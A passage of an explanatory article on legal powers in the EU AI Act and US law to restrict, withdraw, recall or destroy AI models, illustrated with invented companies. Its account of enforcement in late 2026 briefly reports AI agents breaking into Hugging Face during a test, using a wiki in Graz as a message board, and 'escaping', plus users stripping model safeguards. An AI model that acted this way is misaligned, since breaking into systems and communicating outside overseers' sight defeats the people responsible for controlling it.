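# Legal powers to restrict, withdraw or recall AI models and to destroy tainted systems

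## What does it mean to restrict, withdraw, recall or destroy an AI model?

An artificial intelligence model is software that has learned from very large amounts of data to perform tasks such as answering questions, writing computer code or producing images. Companies that train these models rent out access to them, build products on them, and sometimes publish them for anyone to download. Occasionally a company releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, or that it had no right to build the way it did. Public authorities and courts have some legal means of acting even when the model is already in use. They can limit who may have it, stop its supply, take it back from users, or order the company to destroy it.

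The European Union has a dedicated statute, the AI Act, which applies the methods of product safety regulation to AI. The United States has no federal counterpart, and American authorities have relied on older export and consumer protection laws.

Suppose a model with millions of users proves good at helping them break into computer networks, or its maker trained it on medical records the company had no right to hold. A regulator who learns of this has to decide what needs to stop. Keeping the model from certain buyers may be enough. The regulator may have to end new sales but let existing customers keep using the model. If existing use is dangerous, the regulator needs the model switched off everywhere. If the problem is how the company made the model, switching it off still leaves the company with a model it should never have had.

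On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission (the EU's executive), about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His list did not include destruction, and neither does the current text of Article 93 of the AI Act, the power he was describing (European Commission, *Article 93*). The best-known orders to delete models come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

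### The layers of an AI product

The effect of each measure depends on which part of an AI product it applies to. Brindle, an invented company with a popular chatbot, can serve as an example.

Brindle first trains a model, Brindle-2, on a large body of text. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. *Background*, a chapter by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the weights as the values that determine how a model behaves. The weights are files, and anyone who has them, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model. A copy works as well as the original.

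Brindle keeps the model's weights on servers it controls and gives nobody a copy. Customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send a question over the internet and get an answer back. Brindle can watch the traffic, refuse a request, close an account, or turn the service off for everybody at once.

Most of the public uses the model through Brindle Chat, an app that adds a chat window, user accounts and a filter for harmful requests, and never through the API. The AI Act treats the model and the app as different things. According to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

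A company other than Brindle can build a product on Brindle's model. Oakwell, a tutoring firm that is also fictional, pays for API access to Brindle-2 and sells schools a homework helper that runs on it. Under the Act, Brindle is the provider of the model, Oakwell is a downstream provider, and a school that uses the helper is a deployer. An order that shuts off Brindle-2 also disables Oakwell's product, though Oakwell may have done nothing wrong. An order against the homework helper leaves Brindle-2 running for everyone else.

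Now suppose that Brindle once published the weights of an older model, Brindle-1, for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. People run Brindle-1 on their own computers, where Brindle cannot see how they use it. They can also train it further on new data, which takes much less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. NTIA warns that hostile users can strip out the safeguards this way and pass the altered model on. Developers who release weights "cannot rescind access" to them. Brindle could ask Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, to take the files down, but the copies already downloaded would keep circulating. The French developer Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central host that could take the files down.

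Legal pressure can still have some effect after open weights are released. Large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA points out, and these have identifiable operators and locations. But controls on open weights work best before release, and much of the evidence that would justify them may appear only afterwards.

EU legislators have taken the difference into account. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, among other changes. Under Recital 12, a provider whose users get round its safeguards must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released it, for example as open source. A provider that keeps effective control, for instance through a web interface,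 may also have to follow up cases of misuse. So Brindle would have to do more about misuse of Brindle Chat than about misuse of an image generator it had given away.

### The four remedies

A restriction keeps the model available but limits who may have it or what the company may supply it for. A government might forbid Brindle to serve customers in certain countries, or allow only vetted security researchers to use the version that is good at hacking. Developers already limit access voluntarily by giving weights to selected researchers or releasing a model in stages. Customers the restriction doesn't cover may notice no change.

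A withdrawal stops further supply. If a kettle is withdrawn, shops stop selling it, but people who already bought one keep it. For Brindle, a withdrawal would mean no new customers and no new products built on Brindle-2. The distinction between new supply and what customers already have is harder to apply to a service that a company supplies afresh with every question a customer sends.

A recall applies to a product that users already have. To recall Brindle-2, Brindle would have to disable it for existing customers, including Oakwell, whose homework helper would stop working until Oakwell found another model. Recalling an open-weight model would mean getting strangers who downloaded it to delete their copies.

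After a recall, Brindle still has the weights, so it can study them, repair the fault and release the model again. Destruction prevents this because the company must delete the model, and often the data used to build it too. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement when the reason is that the company built the model with data it obtained unlawfully. Disgorgement is an old legal term for making a wrongdoer give up what it gained by the wrong, and a company that kept the model would keep the benefit of the unlawful data. Disgorgement therefore doesn't depend on whether the model endangers users. Brindle could be ordered to destroy a harmless model that recommends recipes if it trained the model on stolen data. If a model is dangerous but Brindle built it with lawful data, a recall may be the right response.

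### Recall and withdrawal in the AI Act

EU law defines two of the four terms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its online guide to the AI Act, reproduces the definitions.

- Under Article 3(16), a recall is any measure that aims to get an AI system back to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use, once the provider has made it available to deployers.
- Under Article 3(17), a withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

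Point 10 defines "making available" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so Brindle is not exempt if it gives its chatbot away free.

Both definitions depend on the aim of a measure, so on a literal reading Brindle carries out a recall when it sets about disabling the system, even if a few installations survive. Disabling the system is enough, which suits software, since nothing has to be returned to the manufacturer. Oddly, the definition of recall mentions deployers but not private users. Under point 4, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That covers a school using the homework helper but not a teenager who chats with Brindle Chat at home, though a measure that disables the system for deployers would usually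 disable it for her too.

More important, both definitions cover only AI systems. Article 3(63) separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can integrate into many products. Brindle-2 is such a model. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model", but Article 3 does not define those terms for models. The July 2026 amendments did not fill this gap. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks what changed, shows the old wording in both places. Anyone applying Article 93 has to use the definitions for AI systems by analogy, and it is not obvious how much of them applies to models.

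Article 3 does not define restriction or destruction. Article 93 partly clarifies restriction by referring to restricting "the making available on the market", so the limit applies to the provider's supply.

### Four legal routes

Four bodies of law can lead to one of these remedies, and they differ in what triggers them and who decides.

**Product safety law** applies when a product endangers people or breaks the rules for putting it on sale, and a regulator decides whether to act. **Privacy and consumer law** applies when a company has collected or used personal data unlawfully or misled its customers. A data protection authority decides in Europe, and the FTC, sometimes together with a court, decides in the United States. **Export and national security law** applies when a government judges that foreign access to a technology threatens its security. The executive branch makes that judgment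 itself, usually through the Commerce Department in the United States. **Court remedies** apply when someone sues a company for infringing their rights, such as copyright in the training data, and a judge decides the case.

On the AI Act's product safety route, the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models and, as the law-firm commentary on Mondaq explains, the AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. National authorities handle most other systems. Brindle would answer to the AI Office for both Brindle-2 and Brindle Chat, and Oakwell would answer to a national authority for the homework helper. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers against model providers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

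Authorities can also act without an accident or a proven danger. Under Article 83, which the European Commission's *Article 83* page summarises, a national authority that finds a high-risk AI system without its technical documentation or safety marking first gives the provider a deadline to fix the problem. If the provider does not, the authority can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system.

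The routes overlap. The European ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented began to apply on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, but The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can also go directly to court. Brindle could face several routes at once. If it had trained Brindle-2 on stolen medical records and the model also helped hackers, a data protection authority might act over the data while the AI Office acted over the hacking, and a foreign ministry's worries about espionage might lead to export limits. Each authority would seek its own remedy, and satisfying one would not release Brindle from the others.

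### Orders and companies' own decisions

Companies also pull models without any order. Brindle might retire Brindle-2 because a newer model is cheaper to run, or switch it off overnight because it has started giving dangerous medical advice. The effect on customers can be the same as in a recall, but Brindle can reverse its own decision the next morning, whereas an order binds the company until the authority lifts it or a court sets it aside, and disobeying it brings penalties.

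The reason a company gives for a shutdown is therefore worth checking. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched off two of them for every customer because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" on such grounds. The government had restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to comply.

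In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. A shutdown mechanism is useful to a regulator, who can hardly have a model switched off if its developer has no means of doing so. But the pledge gives no authority the right to demand that a company use it.

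Some cases fall between an order and a company's own decision. The European Commission describes informal technical talks with providers as the AI Office's first choice, ahead of its formal powers. If Brindle changed or pulled a model after such talks, it would be acting under pressure but without an order. But under Article 93, a provider whose model poses large-scale risks can offer commitments during a formal dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding by decision. American agencies reach a similar result with consent orders, in which a company accepts the agency's terms without a trial. Binding commitments and consent orders both count as orders because the company, having agreed, can no longer change its mind. Orders are the subject here, and companies' own decisions appear only where they affect what an order can achieve.

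## What can the European Commission do to a general-purpose AI model?

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Commission's AI Office as having "sole authority" over them, so a German regulator worried about Brindle-2 would have to take the matter to the Commission.

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers, and Article 101 adds fines. The Commission would normally question the company, then test the model, then request that the company repair, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act does not require the Commission to follow this order, and it does not specify how much the Commission must establish before requesting a recall.

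### The duties that providers can breach

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and show it to regulators on request, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

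Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. A model can belong to this group because it is very capable or because it strongly affects the EU market in some other way, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. The provider must notify the Commission of such a model. Under Article 55 it must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to do this, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

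The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Under Article 111, a company that put a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Brindle published Brindle-1 in 2024, the Commission could not yet fine it for a missing training summary. Models released in 2026 get no grace period. While the July 2026 amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems would not directly affect the Commission's powers over models.

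### Questions and tests

Articles 91, 92 and 93 allow but do not require the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission makes a formal demand. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks, which are separate from this dialogue.

A case can also start outside the Commission. Under Article 89, a downstream provider can complain that the company behind its model has broken the rules. A well-supported complaint can supply the facts for an inquiry, according to commentary on Mondaq. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if it needs that information for its work.

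A request for information under Article 91 is the mildest formal power. The Commission can make one without evidence of a breach, as long as it needs the information to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one each time. Brindle's lawyers could answer for the company, but Brindle would remain responsible for any errors.

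If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test the model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* page does not require earlier answers to have been inadequate for tests of this second kind. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

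The Commission can demand very broad access for these tests. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. Besides using the model through an API, the Commission can ask to inspect its source code and weights, examine the servers that host it, and alter its state while it is running. It can ask for every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do.

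The Commission may hire independent experts for the work. It must first check whether an expert and the provider share owners or staff, and whether they have had any contracts with each other in at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

A company that refuses access risks a fine. But Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials search a provider's offices, though the AI Office can do so for some AI systems, as the Mondaq commentary explains.

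### What the Commission may request

Under Article 93(1), which the European Commission reproduces in its online guide, the Commission may ask three kinds of thing of a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- under point (a), to "take appropriate measures to comply with the obligations" in Articles 53 and 54;
- under point (b), to "implement mitigation measures", if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
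- under point (c), to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The requirement of a serious and substantiated concern appears only in point (b), on mitigation. Does it govern withdrawal and recall too?

One argument against a literal reading is that the Commission would have to test a model before asking for a better safety filter, but not before asking the provider to recall it. A recall does far more damage to a provider and its customers than a filter does, and EU law generally expects authorities to choose the mildest measure that works.

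The text still favours the literal reading, because Article 93 lists the powers separately and attaches the threshold only to mitigation. Recital 164, as reproduced on the EU legislation website Springlex (2024), likewise ties mitigation to "identified systemic risks" but adds restriction, withdrawal and recall without that condition. The difference also has a practical reason. If Brindle refused to let the AI Office test Brindle-2, the Commission could never show the concern that point (b) requires. If recall had the same threshold, Brindle could protect its model from recall by refusing the test.

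The Commission can probably request a recall without an Article 92 evaluation, provided it can explain why the recall is necessary and why a milder measure would fail. This reading is consistent with Regnier's remark in September, which confined recall to extreme cases. No court has ruled on the question.

Read literally, point (c) also covers all providers of general-purpose models, since it does not mention systemic risk. The Commission could therefore request the withdrawal of a fairly weak model because its provider persistently refused to publish a training summary. That may not be "appropriate", however, and a fine looks like the more obvious response.

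The Commission cannot simply request that a provider comply with Article 55, which contains the safety duties, because point (a) covers only Articles 53 and 54. If Brindle stopped reporting serious incidents, the Commission could not use point (a) to ask it to resume, but it could fine Brindle for the breach. It could also evaluate the model and, if the tests revealed a serious enough risk, request mitigation under point (b).

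### Is a request binding?

Requests under Article 93 are binding in the sense that the European Commission can fine a company for refusing one. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with a requested measure among the grounds for a fine, and recital 164 presents such requests as a way to make providers' duties "enforceable".

The Commission cannot carry out a recall itself, however, because Brindle controls the servers and only Brindle can turn the model off. The Commission's leverage is the fine, which is capped at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €500 million or less could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and one with €2 billion up to €60 million. The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy to show if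 the company has read the request and ignored it.

If Brindle had a turnover of €2 billion, €500 million of it from the EU, a recall would cost it far more in a year than the maximum fine. Nothing in Article 101 rules out another fine if Brindle keeps refusing, but it is doubtful that the Commission can impose daily penalties, which would put steady pressure on a company. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation has time limits for such payments, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines.

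The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid further action by the Commission by offering binding commitments. The Commission can then declare that it has no further grounds for action, which gives the company a strong reason to offer something substantial. It is less clear what happens if the company breaks those commitments. The Commission can reopen the case under the implementing regulation, but Article 101 does not list broken commitments as grounds for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had also breached one of its ordinary duties, such as the duty to reduce systemic risk.

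### Hearings and fines

Providers have a right to be heard at two points. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights that EU market surveillance law gives to companies that sell ordinary products, including a hearing before an authority takes a measure against them. Article 101 requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings, and to let it respond, before imposing a fine.

The formal proceedings in the implementing regulation concern only fines. The Commission can ask for information, test a model and request measures before it opens proceedings, so Brindle could receive a recall request without facing a formal case. News that the Commission is about to open proceedings against a company is therefore weak evidence about whether a recall is coming.

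Once the provider receives preliminary findings, it has at least 21 days to reply. The draft allowed only 14, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish.

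The Commission has five years to fine a company, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Every new step in the investigation, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the measures it requested do not work, if it relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

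### Urgent orders

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster power that is not in the Act's own text on models. The Commission may "order interim measures" by decision if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. For example, it can order a provider not to make a model available on the market. It must first find, on an initial look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act, which Article 93 does not require for a recall. The regulation provides for these orders only before the Commission opens proceedings, and the reason for that limit is not obvious.

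The Commission kept this provision after CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected to it during consultation on the draft. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a power the Act does not contain. It also warned that an order against a model could disrupt many downstream products and might be technically impossible to carry out for open-source models.

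The objection about legal authority is serious. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which require it to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions orders to keep a model off the market, and Article 93 provides only for requests. A provider that received an interim order would almost certainly raise this objection in court. CCIA Europe also complained that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before such an order. The adopted provision doesn't include that right either, though a provider may be able to rely on Article 94 for a hearing.

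### From a first request to a recall

Suppose Brindle released Brindle-2 in the EU in 2026 as a model with systemic risk. The following January, security researchers show that the model can guide amateurs through an attack on a hospital's computer network. Oakwell complains to the AI Office that Brindle has told it nothing about the problem. The scientific panel sends a qualified alert.

The AI Office talks to Brindle, which plays the matter down. The Commission then sends a request for information, asking for Brindle's own security tests and incident reports within three weeks. Brindle answers on time but leaves out a test that the model failed. If the Commission finds out, it can fine Brindle for the omission alone.

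After consulting the Board, the AI Office decides to test the model. Two independent experts get access to a version without filters, and Brindle turns off its logging. By the end of the afternoon they have a working plan for an attack. This gives the Commission the serious and substantiated concern that point (b) requires, so it hears Brindle's side and then requests mitigation. It wants Brindle to stop the model from giving this kind of help and to verify the identity of customers who use it for security work.

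Brindle could still settle the matter. If it offered to do both things and to let an outside laboratory check the results every month, the Commission might make those promises binding and close the case. Instead, Brindle offers a new filter, which users get around within days.

The Commission next requests a restriction, under which Brindle may supply the model in the EU only to vetted security firms. Some of those firms turn out to be reselling their access, so the Commission hears Brindle again and requests a recall. Brindle has to disable Brindle-2 for everyone who uses it in the EU, including Oakwell.

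If Brindle complies, the model goes offline without formal proceedings, though the Commission could still open them over the missing test. If Brindle refuses, the model stays online while the Commission prepares preliminary findings, waits at least 21 days for a reply and decides on a fine.

The Commission might have skipped most of these steps if attacks on hospitals had already been under way in January. With early evidence of a breach, such as Brindle's failure to reduce a known risk, it could have ordered Brindle to stop supplying the model at once. Brindle would then have had to decide whether to obey an order whose legal basis it could plausibly contest.

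### What the Commission has done so far

As far as public reports show, by 6 December 2026 the Commission had not requested any measure under Article 93, including the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. Nor had it opened formal proceedings against any provider of a general-purpose model.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A Commission official told the publication that the AI Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

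The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks, according to the Mondaq commentary. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

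On 7 September the Commission confirmed it had an incident report from OpenAI, this time about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A few days later Regnier made his statement about recalls. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nothing suggests this was an Article 92 evaluation.

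The Commission asked about the agents' break-ins in the autumn, but accounts of the timing differ. On 17 October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources also date the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had first sent the largest companies general questions about outside testing and monitoring, and then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

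Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had filed incident reports, but admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for a regulator that starts by requesting information, because a provider can answer honestly and still leave out what it has failed to notice. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November.

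On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no further step. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models under test.

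## What can European authorities do to a product built on a model?

EU law treats an AI system such as Oakwell's homework helper much like other products, such as toasters and toys. If the helper endangers pupils and breaks the rules, a public authority can order Oakwell to fix it, stop supplying it or recall it.

Regulation 2019/1020 sets out how market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, work across the EU. Under the AI Act, the word "product" in that regulation includes every AI system within the Act's scope, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Articles 79 to 83 of the Act add procedures designed for AI.

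### From suspicion to order

The main procedure, in Article 79, starts when a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with the AI Act, so a dangerous system that breaks none of the Act's rules passes the evaluation.

If the system fails the evaluation, the authority must require its operator to bring it into line with the Act, withdraw it or recall it. The Act uses "operator" to cover anyone who makes, imports, distributes or uses a system. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days, or less if another product law that covers the system sets a shorter period, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. The evaluation has no deadline, so the 15 days may begin long after the first complaint.

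The operator has to correct the system everywhere in the EU, but the authority's own measures apply only in its own country. If the operator doesn't do enough in time, the authority must ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system there. These measures are provisional because the Commission and other countries' authorities can challenge them.

The authority must tell the Commission and the other EU countries what it has done, what the operator said in its defence, and what kind of breach it found. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists four kinds: a prohibited practice, a high-risk system that fails its requirements, a flaw in the technical standards the provider followed, and a breach of the transparency rules in Article 50. Cases involving prohibited practices follow a faster timetable.

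| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| The operator corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| The Commission or another country's authority objects | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| The Commission settles a dispute | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

If nobody objects in time, the Act treats the measure as justified. If somebody does, the Commission consults the authority and the operator and decides whether the measure is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* page counts both of the Commission's periods from the original notification, so an objection on the thirtieth day of the fast timetable leaves the Commission only 30 more days. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system, for instance by requiring its withdrawal.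 If it rejects the measure, the first country must lift it. This requirement implies that the measure stays in force during the dispute, so a company gains little time by finding a more sympathetic government to object.

Article 80 concerns systems that their providers have classified as not high-risk, according to its heading in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 3*. Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority sets the deadline, and the European Commission's *Article 82* page lists no fixed period for the Commission to review the decision. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, as well as providers that have not registered their system in the EU database or appointed a representative. The authority has seven days after a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system to take appropriate measures under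 Regulation 2019/1020, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the text.

If AI is part of a product such as a medical device, and the law on that product already has an equivalent safety procedure, authorities use that procedure instead of Articles 79 to 83.

### National authorities or the AI Office

National authorities supervise most AI systems and divide the work by sector. A country's product regulators generally handle the AI inside products they already oversee, and its financial supervisors handle the high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services. For high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts, the country must appoint its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

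The AI Office has had sole charge of two groups of systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Digital Omnibus on AI is the officials' name for the July 2026 amendments. The first group is systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as Brindle Chat, and now also those built by another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An assistant inside a designated social network belongs to the second group whoever made its model.

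The old version of the article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider had also developed the model, but it did not exclude national authorities. The new version excludes them, with exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems connected with regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They also supervise outside deployers, so a school that uses Brindle Chat answers to its national authority even though Brindle answers to the AI Office.

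A Spanish authority that finds a serious fault in Brindle Chat therefore cannot order it off the Spanish market. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request to step in. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office has up to four months to reply whether it will. Before banning, withdrawing or recalling the system, the Office must notify the national authority for that market. By contrast, the same Spanish authority could have a small Spanish company's chatbot off the market within weeks of finding a breach.

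Once the AI Office acts, it has stronger powers over Brindle Chat than over Brindle-2. Article 75a lets its officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. They can call on the police if the company obstructs them, and they need a judge's permission where national law requires it.

The AI Office can then order changes by formal decision, after sending the company its preliminary findings. The company gets a "reasonable period" to comply, which Article 75c does not cap at 15 working days. Recital 33 of the European Union's amendments also allows the Office to use the corrective measures in Regulation 2019/1020, but it is unclear whether the Office could use them to order a recall without first issuing preliminary findings.

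Refusing would also cost Brindle more. The AI Office can charge daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, on the most natural reading of an awkwardly worded sentence. With an annual turnover of €2 billion, Brindle could owe about €274,000 a day, or €100 million over a year. The maximum fine for refusing to recall the model is €60 million. The law also expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment about a chatbot, but does not expressly allow one for breaking a commitment about a model.

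### Which rules authorities can enforce now

According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex, the Article 79 procedure applies to high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk.

The high-risk group is the largest in the Act, but authorities cannot use it yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The rules for sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so Articles 82 and 83 apply to no systems until those rules start.

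Even after those dates, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If Oakwell launched an exam-marking tool in 2026 and did not change its design, private schools could keep buying it after December 2027 without Oakwell meeting the high-risk requirements.

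The prohibitions in Article 5 contain no such exemption. Most have applied since 2 February 2025, including the ban on certain kinds of social scoring. The bans on non-consensual sexual images and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026. The ban on non-consensual sexual images covers only realistic images of identifiable people.

A provider breaks the new bans by supplying a system made to produce the forbidden material. It also breaks them if users can reliably get such material from the system without significant technical changes, the provider should have foreseen this, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 suggests that safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make the forbidden material. An advertising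 agency that makes posters with a badly protected image generator does not break them, though the generator's provider may have.

The transparency rules also apply now and require, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the extra time did not cover the other transparency duties.

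This leaves a gap for the danger from frontier models that worries regulators most. Suppose Brindle Chat helps amateurs attack a hospital's network. No prohibition covers that, the chatbot is probably not high-risk, and it tells users that it is a machine. The AI Office would therefore struggle to find a breach to justify an order under Article 79. Article 82 covers dangerous systems that obey the rules, but only if they are high-risk. The Commission would have to act against the underlying model, Brindle-2, under Article 93.

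### A chatbot goes and its model stays

Tansy, also invented, is a Spanish company that sells a companion chatbot built on Brindle-2. Suppose Brindle-2 can also edit photographs, and Brindle Chat blocks requests to undress the people in them, but Tansy has not added a similar block. Its users start uploading pictures of classmates and colleagues, and the chatbot returns convincing nudes.

The Spanish market surveillance authority tests the chatbot and gets the same result every time. On Monday 1 February 2027 it finds that Tansy has breached the new ban and orders it to withdraw and recall the chatbot by 22 February at the latest. If the authority accepts a working filter as a correction, Tansy could add one and keep the chatbot on the market, but it does nothing.

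On 23 February the authority bans the chatbot in Spain, orders its recall there and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have until 25 March to object. If one does, the Commission has until 24 April to decide. If Tansy had merely failed to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and the authority had found that this put them at risk, the deadlines would be 23 May and 23 August.

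Meanwhile, Tansy's chatbot may still be available in France. Tansy must correct it there too, but the Spanish authority cannot enforce that duty in France. French officials must make sure suitable restrictions follow "without undue delay", but Article 79 does not specify whether they may wait until the objection period ends.

Even a ban in all 27 countries would leave a good deal in place:

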